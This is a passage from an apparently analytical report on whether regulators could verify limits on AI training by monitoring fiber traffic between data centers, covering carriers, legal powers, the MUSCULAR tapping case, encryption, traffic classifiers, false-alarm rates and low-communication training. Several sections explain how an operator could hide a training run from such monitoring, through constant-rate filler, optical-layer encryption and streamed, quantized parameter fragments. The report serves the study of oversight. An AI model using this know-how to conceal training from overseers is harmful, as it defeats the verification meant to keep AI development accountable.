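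Recent contracts fit this pattern, but they also show that carriers still own much of the fiber. In July 2026, Verizon said that Google would use Verizon's dark fiber to connect data centers in a deal worth well over $1 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026). Verizon had already agreed to build high-capacity routes between Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, according to Reuters' *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network to power AI* (2025). Its rival Lumen has sold nearly $13 billion of Private Connectivity Fabric, its name for private networks for single customers. Lumen (2026) lists the AI developer Anthropic among the buyers, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) adds Microsoft, AWS and Meta.

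A few companies own most of the long fiber routes in the United States, so an overseer would have few owners to ask. Verizon has over 500,000 route miles of fiber in North America, according to Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google*. A route mile is a mile of cable path, however many fibers the cable contains. Lumen reports over 340,000 route miles in its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US securities regulators, and Zayo claims 224,000. These totals include city networks as well as long-haul routes, and each company counts differently.

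However, a single carrier may not see all of an operator's links. AWS also uses Lumen, Zayo, AT&T and others so that one failure can't cut off a data center, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways*. Even if all these carriers could count bytes, an overseer would have to add up their figures to get the total traffic between two sites.

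Carriers have the best view of offices, smaller companies, and cloud providers that don't build their own networks, because these customers buy finished services. This helps more with hidden sites than with known ones. Each of the forty rented halls in the earlier example would need about eight wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s, and an order like that for an ordinary rented hall should look odd to any carrier. But if the operator used training methods that cut traffic by a factor of 500, each hall would send only about 6 Gbit/s. A carrier could easily mistake that for a busy office's traffic, and would then have no reason to examine the byte counts it had.

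### What the owner of leased dark fiber knows

Traffic is hardest for an outsider to see on dark fiber, because the outside company that owns the link has no traffic counters on it. Suppose a cloud company leases two fiber pairs between campuses 80 kilometers apart. The fiber's owner knows the route, the buildings at each end, the number of fibers, the length of the lease, and how much light the fibers lose. It does not know how many wavelengths of light the customer sends or how much data they carry.

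The owner also couldn't work out the load from the brightness of the light, because transmitters keep sending at full strength when there is no data and fill the gaps with idle signals. At most, it could count the colors in use, which gives the capacity the customer has switched on. To count bytes, it would have to install a network tap to divert some of the light and decode it. Fiber companies monitor their cables, but normally to find breaks and signal loss, not to measure customers' traffic. Converge Digest's *Zayo adds long haul fiber routes and full 400G enablement* reports that Zayo's monitoring covers more than 14,000 route miles.

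The number of leased fibers is weak evidence of the size of a run. Patel and colleagues put typical current deployments at 20 to 60 Tbit/s per fiber pair. The trillion-parameter example would use at most 8% of one pair's capacity, so even the smallest lease would be enough. A much larger lease could serve the same run, with the spare capacity used for backup and other work.

Lumen says in its annual report that it sometimes manages the networks customers build on its dark fiber, so its staff may be able to read the counters even though the customer owns the equipment. Lumen also leases a substantial portion of its own fiber from other companies, so the fiber's owner may be one or more contracts away from the company that uses it. An overseer who asked only the owner could get the name of another carrier instead of the name of the company using the fiber.

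A fiber owner can confirm that two sites have a direct, high-capacity path. An overseer would find it much harder to establish that they have no such path, because it would have to ask every company with fiber near either site. Patel and colleagues note that builders tend to lay fiber along almost any major road, railway or power line, and that most US cities still have plenty of unused fiber.

### What construction reveals before any traffic flows

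New routes take years to build and are hard to hide. Zayo's latest expansion covers 8,000 route miles. According to Zayo, 3,000 of those miles are on six new routes, and the rest add cable along routes it already has. Zayo expects to finish the first routes in 2027 and the last by 2030. Its executives told Fierce Network that the work means dealing with hundreds of municipalities, regulators and many contractors (*Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*). Those dealings leave records that an overseer could read long before the fiber carries any traffic.

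These records make it easier to identify a route than its user. When Zayo announced the expansion in April 2026, it described its main customer only as a leading global AI infrastructure partner, and in August it identified that customer as NVIDIA. Lumen is building a new route between Seattle and Minneapolis with a partner it still declines to name. Lumen has named Anthropic as a customer and described the network for it as covering North America, but has not said which sites that network will connect.

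The customer and route of a fiber network may be public without revealing who uses the fiber. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that NVIDIA is a customer with no ownership stake. Zayo will build, own and operate the network and sell the remaining capacity to others. A Zayo executive told Fierce Network that NVIDIA wanted the build to serve other companies in the industry too. If NVIDIA passes some of its fiber on to the cloud companies that buy its chips, Zayo's contract with NVIDIA may not show which developer uses that fiber for training.

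The size of the new cables also makes it harder to connect them with any particular training run, because they will carry traffic for many customers, most of it unrelated to that run. Zayo puts the project at more than 15 million fiber miles, counting every fiber in a cable separately. Over 8,000 route miles, that averages about 1,900 fibers along each route mile, compared with about 140 across its existing network. Lumen plans to go from 17 million intercity fiber miles at the end of 2025 to 47 million by the end of 2028.

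Besides the 16 routes where Zayo is laying cable, NVIDIA is leasing fiber on eight others that already had enough to spare. A third of the routes in the deal therefore need no construction, and an overseer who relied on building permits would miss them. It would be better to ask for the lease, which ties a customer to a route, but leases are private contracts.

### Legal routes to the data

Governments can compel companies to hand over traffic data, but the relevant laws were written for criminal investigations, espionage, privacy and the control of foreign cables. An overseer of AI training would have to justify its request under one of these purposes or get a new law passed.

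In the United States, the Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the contents of communications. A separate statute covers collecting metadata in transit with a pen register, a device that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". To get an order for one, a government lawyer must certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The order lasts up to 60 days, though a court can extend it. A regulator making a routine check on training compute would have no criminal investigation to cite, and it isn't clear that a plain byte count is any of the four listed kinds of information. Court orders under the Stored Communications Act, which covers records a provider already holds, also require a criminal investigation.

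The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks so that they can carry out surveillance orders, but it exempts equipment that supports private networks. That exemption would normally cover a company's links between its own data centers, so the law doesn't give an overseer ready-made access there, where it would be most useful.

Section 222 of the Communications Act comes closer to what an overseer needs. It requires carriers to protect information about a customer's service, including the "amount of use", but to disclose that information to anyone the customer names in writing. An operator could therefore tell its carrier to send usage figures to an overseer. The provision covers telecommunications services, so it may not apply to every private contract. A carrier that leases out dark fiber also has no usage figures to send for it.

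Submarine cables are regulated more tightly. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence, now issued by the Federal Communications Commission, to land or operate a cable between the United States and another country. The government can withhold or revoke licences on security grounds, and has often required owners to sign security agreements to get them. The commission has also collected yearly reports on cable capacity and who holds it. These powers could be used to require traffic reports, but the existing reports cover only capacity, and a domestic link, such as one between Wisconsin and Georgia, doesn't need this licence.

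The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 lists the volume of a communication as traffic data, along with its routing, duration and time. To protect privacy, it requires providers to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it for transmission, with exceptions such as billing, so an overseer who asked for the data months after a training run might find nothing left. Member states can make further exceptions for national security and crime. The directive applies to publicly available services, which leaves out a company's private network. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also covers private networks, because its definition of a telecommunications operator includes anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the country, public or private. But authorities can use its powers only for listed purposes such as national security and serious crime, and checking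 compliance with a limit on AI training is not one of them.

US intelligence agencies have more freedom to collect data abroad than at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts only surveillance that targets Americans or takes place on US territory, according to a 2013 Washington Post report reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes (2014). Collection elsewhere rests mostly on Executive Order 12333, which sets out the agencies' basic powers. The report says the National Security Agency (NSA) depended on secret arrangements with foreign telecommunications companies or allied agencies for access abroad.

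### The tapping of Google's and Yahoo's links

The best-documented case of outsiders observing private links between data centers is MUSCULAR, a program the NSA ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. It became public in October 2013 through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a reprint of the Washington Post's story, reports that the agencies copied entire data flows between Google's and Yahoo's data centers from undisclosed points outside the United States. GCHQ put the copies in a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the companies' internal data formats and filtered out what analysts did not want, such as the output of Google's web crawler. In one 30-day period, the program sent about 181 million records to NSA headquarters.

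Google and Yahoo reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their exclusive use, and insiders said they had reason to think these networks were safe. In NANOG's *latest Snowden docs show NSA intercepts all Google and Yahoo DC-to-DC traffic*, a discussion among network engineers, one participant wrote that most providers assume only they and the fiber's supplier can access their dark fiber. Google said it had not known about the NSA's interception.

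According to BizWest's *N.Y. Times* (2013), a summary of the newspaper's reporting, people who knew the companies' infrastructure believed that the agencies had reached the traffic through cables owned by carriers such as Verizon and Level 3. Level 3, which Lumen bought in 2017, provided Google's data links. It said that it complied with the laws of each country where it operated and that governments generally prohibit disclosure of any assistance they receive. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Eavesdropping on Google and Yahoo Networks*, found this reply suspiciously uninformative. This doesn't prove that Level 3 gave anyone access, but it suggests that a fiber owner without any counters could still enable monitoring, since it controls the places where someone else could install a tap.

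An overseer would need to collect far less than MUSCULAR did. In the trillion-parameter example, buffering three days of traffic in both directions would take more than 100,000 TB of storage, while per-second byte counts for the same period would fit on a memory stick.

Google and Yahoo both encrypted the traffic between their data centers. This put the contents out of reach, though encryption often leaves volume and timing visible to a tap. Google had approved its plan in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Google encrypts data amid backlash against NSA spying*. After the Post published more slides, a Google engineer announced that all the traffic shown in them was now encrypted, according to Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*. Yahoo had no announced plans to encrypt its links when the story broke but soon promised to do so, according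 to Data Center Knowledge's *Yahoo Will Encrypt All Data Moving Between its Data Centers*. The Next Web (2014) reports that Yahoo finished by the end of March 2014.

Google was also laying its own undersea cables. Sanger and Perlroth write in *Google is encrypting more data as it moves between servers* that the project began as a way to cut costs and extend the company's influence, but later also aimed to give it more control over its customers' data. For an overseer interested only in traffic volume, this may matter more than encryption, because each cable the operator owns leaves one fewer outside company that could give access.

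MUSCULAR is strong evidence that a capable state can observe private links without the operator's consent, but much weaker evidence that a regulator could. The collection took place abroad, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* notes that the US intelligence court had no oversight there. In 2011 that court had ruled illegal a smaller program that used similar methods on US cables. A link between two American campuses may never leave the country, in which case American agencies could not rely on the looser rules for foreign collection. Another state might tap the link, but would find it hard to use the results in a treaty dispute without revealing the tap.

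### Flow records for sale

A government can also buy traffic data. Many routers produce flow records, which typically give the two internet addresses exchanging data, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes, but not the contents. Some network operators share these records with security firms, which use them to trace attacks and sell other parties access to them. In 2022 Senator Ron Wyden wrote to US inspectors general that several military agencies had bought such data from the firm Team Cymru. The Stored Communications Act leaves room for this trade. It generally bars providers that serve the public from volunteering customer records to the government, but it lets them give records other than contents to private parties.

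Flow records would be accurate enough to measure large transfers. Routers often record only a sample of packets, such as one in 10,000, to save work. A 2 TB gradient exchange takes about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so a router sampling at that rate would record around 130,000 of them, enough to estimate the volume to within 1%.

Flow records are limited mainly by coverage, because they come from routers whose owners choose to share them, and a cloud company has no reason to share records from its private links. A buyer of these records would most likely see the two Fairwater sites' traffic with the public internet but not the traffic between them. Scattered machines on ordinary internet connections would be easier to find, because an analyst could look for a group of addresses that repeatedly exchange similar amounts of data at the same times. But many machines can share one address,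 and machines that reach each other through a rented private network would appear only as connections to that network's provider.

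## What traffic analysis could and could not establish

Operators commonly encrypt traffic between data centers, so even an overseer who tapped every link between two sites probably could not read it. The overseer would have to rely on traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from metadata (the endpoints, volume, timing and direction of the traffic). How much this can establish depends on how the operator encrypts the traffic and on what else uses the links.

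### What encryption leaves visible

The internet layer of a network puts data into packets and addresses each one to its destination machine. Below it, the Ethernet layer puts each packet into a frame addressed to the next device on the route, and the optical layer at the bottom sends the frames as light. An operator can encrypt at any of these layers, and encrypting at a lower one leaves less for a tap on the fiber to pick up.

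| Where the operator encrypts | What a tap can still pick up | What it can no longer pick up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet layer (IPsec tunnel) | addresses of the two gateways, size and time of each packet | contents, and the machines behind the gateways |
| Ethernet layer (MACsec) | hardware addresses of the devices at each end, size and time of each frame | contents, and all internet addresses |
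| Optical layer (whole signal) | wavelengths in use and their data rate | contents, frame sizes, and the gaps between frames |

An overseer can still count bytes and measure the timing of bursts when traffic is encrypted with IPsec or MACsec, the standard methods for the network and link layers. The encryption adds a few percent to the volume, which hardly matters here. But the overseer can no longer tell individual machines apart. If thousands of chips at one site exchange gradients with thousands at the other, the tap picks up a single stream between two devices.

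Encryption at the optical layer can also hide the timing. An overseer with a tap can normally distinguish data from the idle signals between frames, but not if the operator encrypts the whole signal. A 400 Gbit/s wavelength then appears to carry 400 Gbit/s constantly, whether the sites are training a model or doing nothing, so the overseer learns only the link's capacity. An operator can get the same result at a higher layer by sending filler. Since 2023, IPsec has had a standard mode that can send packets of equal size at a constant rate.

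Sending filler to keep a link's traffic at a constant rate costs money on a service billed by use, but on dark fiber, where the light is on anyway, it costs little beyond the encryption equipment. Companies also buy that equipment for ordinary security, so a constant rate is no sign that an operator is hiding a training run. The filler doesn't affect the counters in the operator's own routers, which count frames before the optical equipment encrypts them, but outsiders have no access to those counters.

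Moving the tap inside the data center may not help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, warns that chips may encrypt even the data they send each other, especially if the operator uses Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that protect data during processing.

### Other traffic on the same links

Even if the overseer can still see the volume and timing of traffic, they have to rule out other work that moves data between data centers. The table compares such work with synchronous training of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, in which two sites each send 2 TB every 10 seconds.

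| Traffic | Volume | Direction | Rhythm | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous training | 1.6 Tbit/s each way | equal in every step | repeats every step | weeks to months |
| Storage replication (copying new data to another site as users save it) | can be very large | depends on where users save data | follows users' days and weeks | permanent |
| Backup | can be very large | mostly one way | nightly or weekly | hours at a time |
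| Dataset copy | as much as the link can carry | one way | none | minutes to days |
| Checkpoint copy (saved state of a training run) | about 14 TB per copy | one way | regular, perhaps hourly | as long as the run |
| New parameters for a model in use | about 2 TB per copy | one way | irregular, at each release | seconds to minutes |
| Inference (answering users' requests) | usually small | both ways, unequal | follows users' days | permanent |
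| Scientific simulation | varies widely | roughly equal | repeats every time step | hours to months |
| Transfer of scientific data | can be very large | mostly one way | follows the instrument or project | hours to years |

High traffic volume rules out most inference. If a model wrote a million answers at once, each at 100 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, the text would use 3.2 Gbit/s, a five-hundredth of the rate in the training example. Video would need far more, as would a system that reads prompts at one site and writes answers at another, which has to send the model's intermediate results between them. High volume does not rule out storage replication or backup, since a large cloud company may have enormous amounts of both.

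A link that stays busy at 1.6 Tbit/s for three months must be carrying something other than a one-off copy of a dataset. The 54 trillion tokens in the example run's training data would take up about 216 TB at 4 bytes each, and the link could carry them in 18 minutes. Even a video collection of 100,000 TB would take less than six days.

Balanced traffic is unlikely to come from backups, dataset copies or parameter releases. The overseer has to check the balance over intervals of seconds, because two sites that back each other up might send equal amounts over a day, though they are very unlikely to do so in every 10-second interval. But an overseer who looked only for balanced traffic would miss reinforcement learning split between sites.

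An analyst can use the timing of traffic to rule out work that follows human activity. Storage replication and inference rise in the day and fall at night, while a training run keeps the same pace at night and on weekends. Checkpoint copies are harder to rule out, because they come at regular intervals for as long as a run lasts. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure, and with a common training method each checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter. If two unrelated runs each sent an hourly checkpoint to the other's site, the link would carry regular bursts in both directions for months. The traffic would average 31 Gbit/s each way. Nobody should mistake that for ordinary synchronous training of the same model, but an overseer looking for the much smaller exchanges of low-communication training could easily be misled.

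Scientific simulation is the hardest alternative to AI training to rule out from traffic alone. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and the machines that handle neighbouring blocks exchange boundary values after every time step. The traffic is regular and fairly balanced, and it can last for weeks. Engineers rarely split such simulations across distant sites, because many of them exchange data several times a second and would spend most of their time waiting for it. But an overseer would rule out a simulation mainly by knowing who owns the sites. An AI developer is unlikely to be running weather models on its campuses, but if the sites are unlisted, the overseer may not know who owns them.

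The rhythm of training can be detectable even on a busy link. If the example run shared a link with other traffic that averaged 10 Tbit/s and varied randomly by about 2 Tbit/s from one second to the next, its bursts would be hard to make out in any single step. However, the overseer could cut an hour of measurements into 360 pieces of 10 seconds and average them. Averaging would reduce the random variation by the square root of the number of pieces, to about 0.1 Tbit/s, but preserve the bursts, because they fall in the same place in each piece. This works only if the steps keep almost exactly the same length. If each step took 0.1% longer than the overseer assumed, the error would grow to 3.6 seconds within an hour and blur the pattern, so the overseer would have to keep adjusting the estimated step length.

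Low traffic can be more conclusive than high traffic. If all the links between two sites together averaged 10 Gbit/s, each site could send only 12.5 GB in a 10-second step, enough for the gradients of a model with about 6 billion parameters at two bytes each. An overseer who was sure they had found every link could rule out ordinary synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model across the two sites with 10-second steps. Reinforcement learning and low-communication training would still be possible.

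### What classifiers have shown

For over a decade, researchers have trained software to classify encrypted traffic, usually to identify the website or app that produced it. Many studies report accuracies above 90%. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that includes new experiments, found that some of this success is illusory. Several popular test datasets contained mostly unencrypted traffic. In one, which researchers use to study private network connections, 98.9% of the sessions were unencrypted.

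Wickramasinghe and colleagues then tested two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, on modern encrypted traffic from ten websites at a time. With their original settings, the classifiers averaged 91% and 93% accuracy. When the researchers randomized addresses and other details that identify a particular connection rather than the kind of traffic, and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell to 59% and 68%. Given only the encrypted contents, ET-BERT scored 12% and YaTC 30%, where guessing would score 10%. YaTC improved to 39% when the researchers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, so it had been using only the length of the contents.

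These experiments show that the classifiers relied on shortcuts, which may not exist on another network. They don't measure how much accuracy drops in the field, because the researchers masked data in existing collections instead of testing the classifiers on live networks. The experiments also didn't cover classifiers based on volume and timing, the kind an overseer would need. Those could make the same mistake. A classifier that learned from one company's links might recognise that company's switches rather than AI training, and the overseer would find out only by testing it on an operator whose links it had not learned from.

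The closest experiments on traffic volume and timing come from federated learning, in which devices train a shared model, each on its own data. Each device sends an update to a server, which combines the updates and sends back a new model. This setup resembles a small multi-site run with a hub. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish devices training convolutional networks, often used for images, from those training recurrent networks, which process sequences.

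Shuvo and colleagues connected a small NVIDIA computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a desktop server and recorded the size, direction and timing of packets at the Wi-Fi access point. They cut the recordings into windows of 250 to 300 seconds. One classifier used summary statistics for the whole window, such as packets per second. Another used details such as the number of packets of each length, and a final step combined the two classifications.

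The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of its targets and most of its alarms are right. When the test contained only familiar types of model, the combined classifier scored 0.99 for convolutional networks and 0.98 for recurrent ones. When the researchers added unfamiliar types, the scores fell to about 0.91 and 0.88. The classifier still found all the convolutional networks, but around 15% of its alarms for them were false. In one version of this harder test, the summary statistics alone did about as well as the combination, which is mildly encouraging for an overseer, who may have only coarse measurements. Scores generally rose as the window grew from one minute to four, and fell once it passed seven.

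FLARE's experiment was very different from a test on links between data centers. It used three devices, small models and one Wi-Fi network, and each device trained only one model at a time. The recurrent networks all trained on sequences while the convolutional ones trained mostly on images, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences in the data or model size. FLARE also tested whether traffic reveals the type of model being trained, but an overseer first needs to know whether the traffic comes from training at all.

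A follow-up paper, *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), suggests that even coarser measurements can work. On a 5G mobile network, an eavesdropper can't pick out packets, but can decode the messages in which the base station tells each device when it may send and how much. Using only these messages, FLINT sorted models into three families, including transformers, the design behind large language models, with an average F1 score of 0.93. The researchers argue that traffic volume is a poor way to distinguish models with similar numbers of parameters, and that the timing pattern of training is needed to separate them. FLINT also ran on a testbed with three devices.

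Much larger training jobs have left recognisable patterns inside a single cluster. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a large training platform has used since October 2024 to find faults. The platform's customers don't disclose what they run, so the system works from flow records. It puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. From one minute of records, it sorted 2,880 GPUs into 19 training jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers.

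The system also works out how each job divides its model. It identifies the boundaries between steps from sudden changes in the intervals between transfers. Within a step, pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, while gradient exchanges consist of transfers of several sizes. Jiang and colleagues report that the system classified every connection correctly on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs. In another job of that size, it reconstructed step timing to within 0.3%.

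The rhythm of large-scale training is regular enough to measure precisely from metadata. But the platform's engineers had the address of every GPU and a map of the cluster, information that encryption on a link between sites would hide. They also knew the machines were used for training, so the system didn't have to distinguish training from backups or simulations.

*Heimdallr* (2025) studies the wide-area networks that connect data centers, which are more relevant here, but the traffic it analyses is less relevant because it comes from the controllers that manage those networks. These controllers synchronize periodically, and the system infers how they are organised from the timing of their encrypted messages. This shows that regular exchanges can stay recognisable on such networks, but management messages are very different from terabytes of gradients. There appears to be no published test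 of recognising AI training from encrypted traffic on working links between data centers, so nobody can say how often an overseer would miss a run or raise a false alarm.

### False alarms when runs are rare

Even a good classifier could produce mostly false alarms if prohibited runs are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 busy links and 5 of them carry a prohibited run. A classifier detects 90% of these runs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other links. All these numbers are invented, and the error rates may be optimistic. On average, the classifier would flag 4.5 of the 5 prohibited runs and about 20 of the 995 other links. The share of alarms that are right would be

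4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) = 18%

The same classifier would be far more useful for a few known sites than for a search across a whole country:

| Links the overseer examines | Links with a prohibited run | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 between known sites, already under suspicion | 3 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 1,000 busy links | 5 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
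| 100,000 links of all kinds | 5 | 4.5 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The high figure for known sites depends on the overseer having good reason to suspect them before examining the traffic. In the search among 100,000 links, the classifier could raise a false alarm on no more than about one link in 22,000 if even half of its alarms were to be right. The results for FLARE can't show whether that rate is achievable. In its harder test, 15% of alarms were false, but that share reflects how common each type of model was in the test and would grow on a network where the target is rare.

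Testing the flagged links again would help only if the errors were independent. In that case, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 4 true alarms and 0.4 false ones among the 1,000 links. But a simulation that looks like training in the first test will probably look like training in the second. To remove such errors, the overseer would need a different kind of evidence, such as power or chip records.

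Whether 20 false alarms are too many depends on what the overseer does about them. Making 24 requests for records to find four or five prohibited runs could be worthwhile, but if each alarm leads to a public accusation or a treaty dispute, four wrong accusations for every right one would soon discredit the overseer.

### From heavy traffic to a broken rule

To accuse an operator of breaking a rule on training compute, an overseer would have to establish a series of claims:

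1. The sites exchange a lot of data.
2. The exchange looks like training.
3. The exchange belongs to one run.
4. The run exceeds a FLOP threshold.
5. The run breaks a rule.

Byte counts can show that two sites exchange a lot of data, unless the operator keeps traffic on the link at a constant rate. If the overseer can also time the bursts, the traffic could be fairly strong evidence that two known sites are training a model together. Few other workloads would send more than a terabit per second each way, in balance at every step, for weeks. This inference is based on reasoning about those workloads, since nobody seems to have tested it in the field.

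Showing that the exchange belongs to one run is harder. Two runs that use the link at the same time should usually produce two rhythms, which an overseer might be able to separate. Successive runs are harder to distinguish from one long run. Developers often train the same model several times with different settings, and twenty five-day runs with the same model and batch size would produce almost the same traffic as one 100-day run. The pauses between them would look like pauses after a failure. In the trillion-parameter example, the 100-day run would use about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if every token passed through the whole model, but each five-day run would use only about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cover only the long run.

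Even if the overseer could be certain that there was only one run, traffic would not give its total compute. For ordinary data parallelism between two sites, the total is roughly

*C* = 6 × *a* × (*V*/*b*) × *B* × (*T*/*t*)

The overseer can measure the bytes each site sends per step (*V*), the length of a step (*t*), and the length of the run (*T*). Dividing *V* by the bytes per gradient entry (*b*) gives the number of parameters, and *T*/*t* gives the number of steps. The overseer can't measure *b*, the share of the parameters that each token uses (*a*), or the number of tokens per step (*B*).

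| Unknown quantity | Range assumed here | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes per gradient entry (*b*) | 1 to 4 | 4-fold |
| Share of parameters used per token (*a*) | 1/18 to 1 | 18-fold |
| Tokens per step (*B*) | 10 million to 180 million | 18-fold |

Together these leave the total uncertain by a factor of almost 1,300. If the overseer measured 2 TB per step, 10-second steps and a run of 100 days, the total could be anywhere from 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lies well inside that range. A chip count would lower the upper end. If the two sites had 100,000 H100 chips between them, working at 30% of their peak speed for one-byte arithmetic, they could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, which is still above the threshold.

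The formula also assumes that the overseer has guessed the training method correctly. If the operator had split the model's layers between the sites, 2 TB per step would correspond to 100 million tokens for a model with a width of 10,000, and the overseer could not tell from the traffic how many layers the model had. With reinforcement learning, traffic would be even less useful for estimating compute. The overseer would have to get the total compute from another source, such as chips that provide signed measurements of their own work, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses.

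A run above a threshold may also be legal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers agreements that would forbid training above a set amount of compute, or training without a licence. It adds that an agreement might restrict the training data or the algorithms. Traffic can't show whether an operator has a licence or what data it used. The ten verification methods the paper examines, which range from satellite images to reports by the chips, do not include monitoring traffic between sites.

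Permitted runs would add to the false alarms. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 links in the earlier example carried permitted multi-site runs. A classifier that detected 90% of all training would flag, on average, 36 of these, 4.5 prohibited runs, and about 19 (2%) of the remaining 955 links. Only about one alarm in thirteen would point to a prohibited run. Better traffic measurements would not help much, because permitted and prohibited runs can send the same data.

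Proposals for deciding whether a run complied therefore require more than metadata. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), inspectors compare logs from the chips with a training record that the operator must keep. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center, so that the operator can later be asked to show which declared work produced that data.

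Traffic metadata would be more useful if operators had to declare their multi-site runs in advance. The overseer could set aside the links with declared runs and require the operator to explain any others that appeared to carry training. The overseer would not have to estimate FLOP from byte counts. A limit on the data rate between sites would require even less traffic analysis, because a reliable byte count could show a breach whatever the sites were doing.

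## How low-communication training weakens the signal

An overseer can recognise ordinary synchronous training because the sites exchange full gradients at every step. The case for monitoring therefore depends on operators being unable to shrink or reshape that exchange easily. Low-communication training, which engineers developed for slow links, is the most serious challenge to this assumption. Some variants mainly lower the average traffic rate, while others flatten the bursts or make their timing less regular.

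### Many steps alone, then one exchange

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning at Google DeepMind. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All *N* replicas start from the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each replica takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others. Replica *i* ends up with the parameters *θ<sub>i</sub>*.
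3. Each replica computes how far it has moved, and an all-reduce averages the results: *Δ* = [(*θ* − *θ*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*θ* − *θ<sub>N</sub>*)] / *N*.
4. An outer optimizer, a second update rule on top of the one used for the local steps, treats *Δ* as if it were a gradient and applies it to *θ*. All replicas start the next round from the result.

DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than the simplest method, subtracting *Δ* in full, which amounts to averaging the replicas' parameters. Douillard and colleagues trained eight replicas on a public collection of web text and matched fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

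The list of changes in step 3 has as many entries as a gradient, so DiLoCo reduces traffic only by sending data less often. In the trillion-parameter example, if the sites synchronize every 100 steps, each sends 2 TB every 1,000 seconds instead of every 10, and the average falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s. If they also round each entry to 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), each sends 0.5 TB per round and the average falls to 4 Gbit/s.

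The peak rate doesn't fall in the same way, because the chips have to wait for the exchange to finish. On a 16 Gbit/s link, the 2 TB would take 1,000 seconds and the chips would be idle half the time. To keep the wait to 5% of the total, the exchange would have to finish in about 53 seconds, which requires 300 Gbit/s (or 76 Gbit/s with 4-bit entries). The link would then carry a burst of almost a minute every 17 and a half minutes and nothing in between.

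This makes the overseer's job easier in one respect. Five-minute averages hide the steps of ordinary training, but they would show these bursts clearly on a link with little other traffic. The bursts could be detectable even on a busy link if the overseer averages over many rounds. In the earlier example of a link with 10 Tbit/s of other traffic, the random variation averaged over a single burst is 0.27 Tbit/s, nearly as large as the burst. Averaged over a day's 82 rounds, it falls to 0.03 Tbit/s, a tenth of the burst. Real traffic also drifts over minutes and hours, so the overseer would probably need more than a day.

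### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes most of the burst. It splits the parameters into fragments and synchronizes each at a different time. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the averaged result a few steps later. Quantization shrinks each fragment.

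If the trillion-parameter model had 25 fragments, each synchronized once every 100 steps, the sites would send one every 40 seconds. At 4 bits per entry, each fragment would be 20 GB, and the sites could send it over the full 40 seconds at a constant 4 Gbit/s, leaving no periodic pattern for an overseer to find. The average rate would be the same as for DiLoCo with 4-bit entries, but the peak would fall from 76 Gbit/s to 4 Gbit/s.

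Traffic can be this smooth, but it isn't always. An otherwise idle 400 Gbit/s wavelength could carry each fragment in 0.4 seconds, leaving a short pulse every 40 seconds. How much of the pattern remains depends on the link's capacity and how the software paces its transfers.

Overlapping communication with training also has limits. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without splitting the model into fragments. With a delay of five steps, the most that the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends, training broke down after about 900 steps when the replicas synchronized every 100 steps. It broke down after about 500 steps when they synchronized every 30 with the settings from that paper. The researchers conclude that the fragments are crucial for stable training. Their result suggests that a developer can't simply stretch one huge exchange over a long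 period to lower peak traffic, but it doesn't count against Streaming DiLoCo as a whole, because they rebuilt only one part of the method.

### Letting the sites fall out of step

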